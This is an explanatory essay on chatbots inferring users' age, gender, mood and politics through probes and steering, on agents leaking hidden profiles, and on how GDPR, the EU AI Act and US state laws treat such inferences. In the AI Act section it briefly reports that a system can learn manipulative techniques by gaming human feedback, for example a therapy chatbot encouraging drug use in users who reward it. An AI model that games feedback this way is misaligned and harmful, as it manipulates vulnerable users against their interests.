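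Most participants wanted to keep the dashboard. On a seven-point scale, their wish to see it in future averaged 6.1, and their wish to use its controls averaged 6.0. Five said seeing the inferences was uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, some because they expected the information to be used for targeted advertising. One participant pointed out that a poor user might dislike having to set their own class to "low".

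Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, many of them by changing the settings. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his class to low and got an eight-day itinerary. Three participants got more detailed answers when they pinned their gender to male. Finding bias often lowered people's trust in the chatbot. Ten participants linked their trust to whether the display described them correctly. That is a weaker reason for trust, because a chatbot that has guessed someone's age correctly can still give them a bad exercise plan.

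### Reading the display correctly

The displayed percentage may partly measure how closely someone's messages resemble those of the role-played users, and not only the chatbot's opinion of the user, since Garg's word counter did about as well as these probes. After one woman told the chatbot that she didn't own any dresses, the display classified her as a man with some schooling.

After six turns, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, so women would have more errors to correct. Chen and colleagues warn that with so few participants the difference may not be statistically significant.

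All these figures compare the display with what participants reported about themselves, not with what the chatbot assumed. In several cases the display was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's behaviour, as with a man who kept getting suggestions for dresses. A woman who sees "male" therefore can't tell whether the chatbot is treating her as a man or the probe has misread the chatbot. She could pin "female" and see whether the answer changes, but strong steering might also change an answer that the chatbot had already written for a woman.

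A better evaluation would compare the gender shown on the display with the gender the chatbot's answers imply, separately for men and women. It could also give some participants a display based on word counts. If they liked and trusted it as much as the original, the appeal would come from seeing a profile of oneself, whatever its source.

Pinning replaces one assumption with another, so it doesn't help someone who wants the chatbot to ignore their gender. Removing the direction for gender might help, but in the tests on film recommendations, removal worked for only some models and attributes.

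### Asking the model instead

Asking a chatbot what it assumes about a user is simpler than decoding or probing the model, but it may reveal less. Choi and colleagues found that direct questions recovered users' gender less often than their decoder did. A small experiment on Llama-3.2-3B seems to show a similar gap for age. The experimenter trained probes on 600 of the role-played conversations to sort them into four age groups, with an accuracy of up to 95%. When asked which group the user belonged to, the model overwhelmingly answered "child". It also did badly when it had to reply with a code word for the right age group. Steering it towards the user's real group improved its scores on both tasks.

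The evidence does not yet establish that the model has an estimate of the user's age that it can't report. "Child" came first in the question's list of options, and when an answer named several groups, the experimenter counted the first. A model that tends to pick the first option or repeat the list would produce the same result. The probes may also have detected wording, so the model may have had no estimate to report. The improvement from steering is weak evidence too, because the experimenter supplied the right answer by choosing the steering direction.

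*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) avoids some of these problems by putting a known state into the model. The researchers added directions for pain states to the activations of a Llama and a Qwen model, then asked the models about them. At the token where the model gave its answer, a probe could still identify the state in the last layer, but the answer didn't name it. Part of the state could also be identified from the conversation text. In layers where the added vector could not yet have reached that token directly, traces in the model's earlier answers let the probe pick the right one of seven conditions 37% to 46% of the time in Llama and 72% to 79% in Qwen, compared with 14% for guessing. The experiment shows that information can reach the place where a model answers without appearing in the answer, although these states were not inferences about a user.

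Indirect questions, such as asking the model for a Wikipedia fact box about oneself, may work better, but the result would still depend on the question.

### Logging mood and politics

The same probes would work if the company kept the readings to itself, and they would add very little computation. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token, and a linear probe on 4,096 numbers adds 4,096, less than a millionth as many. The company could infer a user's mood and politics from each message, delete the message and the activations, and keep only the account, the date and the two scores. It could then truthfully say that it doesn't store conversations.

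*DAIQ* (2025), which tests whether models infer demographics from users' questions, warns that systems may collect such inferences into profiles that people cannot inspect, correct or opt out of. A company could build these profiles with probes or by having a model classify the text, and users would not see either method in the chat.

A log can be wrong about most of the people it flags, even if the probe behind it is fairly accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users hold a radical opinion, and a probe detects 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 40 people correctly and 95 wrongly, so only about 30% of the flagged users hold the opinion. Combining many messages from each user would reduce these errors, but someone whom the probe repeatedly misclassifies might stay flagged for years.

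### What an agent's choices reveal

A system that acts on a hidden profile can reveal what is in it. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that deal with other people or businesses on a user's behalf. They found that an outsider could infer facts about the user from the agent's choices, without access to the account or any stored records. For example, an outsider could learn about a user's diet from an agent that keeps choosing vegetarian restaurants.

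This worked on benchmarks, three commercial memory services and a personal agent. Li and colleagues tested the commercial systems only on facts they had confirmed the systems had retained, so the results do not show how much of an ordinary profile would leak. Defences that screened each reply separately left much of the information exposed. A stricter defence, which withheld some choices that depended on the profile, exposed less but made the agent less useful. This trade-off is hard to avoid because the choices that reveal a user's preferences are often the ones that make personalisation useful.

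Developers also cannot rely on a model to withhold private information when it should. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) trained probes that separated appropriate from inappropriate disclosures almost perfectly on examples built from templates. A probe trained on those examples also reached an AUC of up to 0.84 on a separate benchmark, so it had learned more than the templates. Yet Llama-3.1-8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-played scenarios. Sharing was appropriate in half of the scenarios, so if the figure counts only improper disclosures, the model failed in 85 of the other 100. Steering the model along separate directions for the type of information, the recipient and the conditions of sharing cut the disclosure rate to 5%.

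### Inferred opinions under European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data that reveal political opinions, ethnic origin, health and certain other matters unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

Inferred opinions can count as sensitive data under the GDPR. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that a partner's name is sensitive data if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court added that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A company that logs a user as conservative would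 therefore very probably need one of the exceptions to the ban, even if that label is wrong. Mood is not listed as sensitive data, but health data is, and months of low mood readings could point to depression.

It is less clear whether activations that a company discards within seconds are personal data, but on one reading of the GDPR they are. The activations come from an identifiable person's message, and the company running the model could use them to estimate that person's politics. The GDPR's definition of processing includes using and erasing data, so processing does not require storage.

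On the other reading, activations are only a step in a calculation, not a conclusion about the user, and a list of 4,096 numbers does not relate to anyone's politics until somebody trains a probe to interpret it. This argument is stronger for a cloud provider that handles the numbers but cannot link them to a person. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court accepted that data with names removed is not necessarily personal data for every recipient.

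For the chatbot company, the first reading fits the wording of the law better. But if it were enough that someone could decode a political opinion, almost any long chat might count as sensitive, because even posts about religion or sport contain hints of party affiliation. None of these rulings concerned a model's activations. The question becomes much easier once a company runs a probe, because "conservative, 80%" is a new statement about a person, however briefly it exists.

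The GDPR also entitles people to see the data a company holds about them and to have errors corrected. These rights could let people see and correct a stored profile, which is part of what the dashboard offers, but they help little with activations that no longer exist.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The member states' governments agreed their position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they want to keep the current definition of personal data.

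### Manipulation and emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, including subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

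The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on these bans give the example of a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data until significant harm results. The manipulation doesn't have to be intended, and the Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiments. A therapy chatbot that encourages drug use in the few users who reward it could therefore fall under the ban. A system that frightens a mother into vaccinating her toddler probably would not, because vaccination is not a significant harm.

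The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities caused by age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it does not list an anxious mood or a political leaning among those causes.

The rules on emotion recognition apply only to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. The guidelines exclude systems that infer emotions from written text but include those that infer them from typing rhythm. The ban on inferring political opinions, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces, also covers only inferences from biometric data.

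| What a company infers | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Mood, from the words of a chat | outside the rules on emotion recognition |
| Mood, from voice, face or typing rhythm, at work or in education | banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Mood, from the same data elsewhere | allowed, with a duty to inform people |
| Politics, from the words of a chat | outside the ban |
| Politics, from a person's face | banned |

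The guidelines' example for text is a system that analyses the tone of an article, but the same reasoning applies to a chat message. An employer could therefore probe employees' messages to a chatbot for signs of anger without breaching the ban on emotion recognition at work, even though the reason for the ban was the imbalance of power there. The GDPR would still apply. If a voice assistant's model takes sound as input, it computes its activations from the tone of voice as well as the words, so a mood probe on those activations would probably count as emotion recognition. A company that applied a probe like Zhang's to its customers' portraits could likewise breach the ban on inferring politics.

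The duty to inform people about emotion recognition has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. Emotion recognition systems not covered by the ban also count as high-risk, so they will face stricter requirements for testing and human oversight. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the July 2026 amendments, reports that the start of these requirements was delayed by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027.

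### State laws in the United States

California's Consumer Privacy Act treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or psychological trends. Californians can ask companies covered by the law to disclose these profiles. A 2024 amendment added that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The amendment could cover a profile inside a model, but it does not settle whether the law covers activations that disappear after each answer.

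California and New York also have laws on companion chatbots, which offer users something like friendship. Both states want companies to infer when a user is having suicidal thoughts and act on it. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express such thoughts. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect them.
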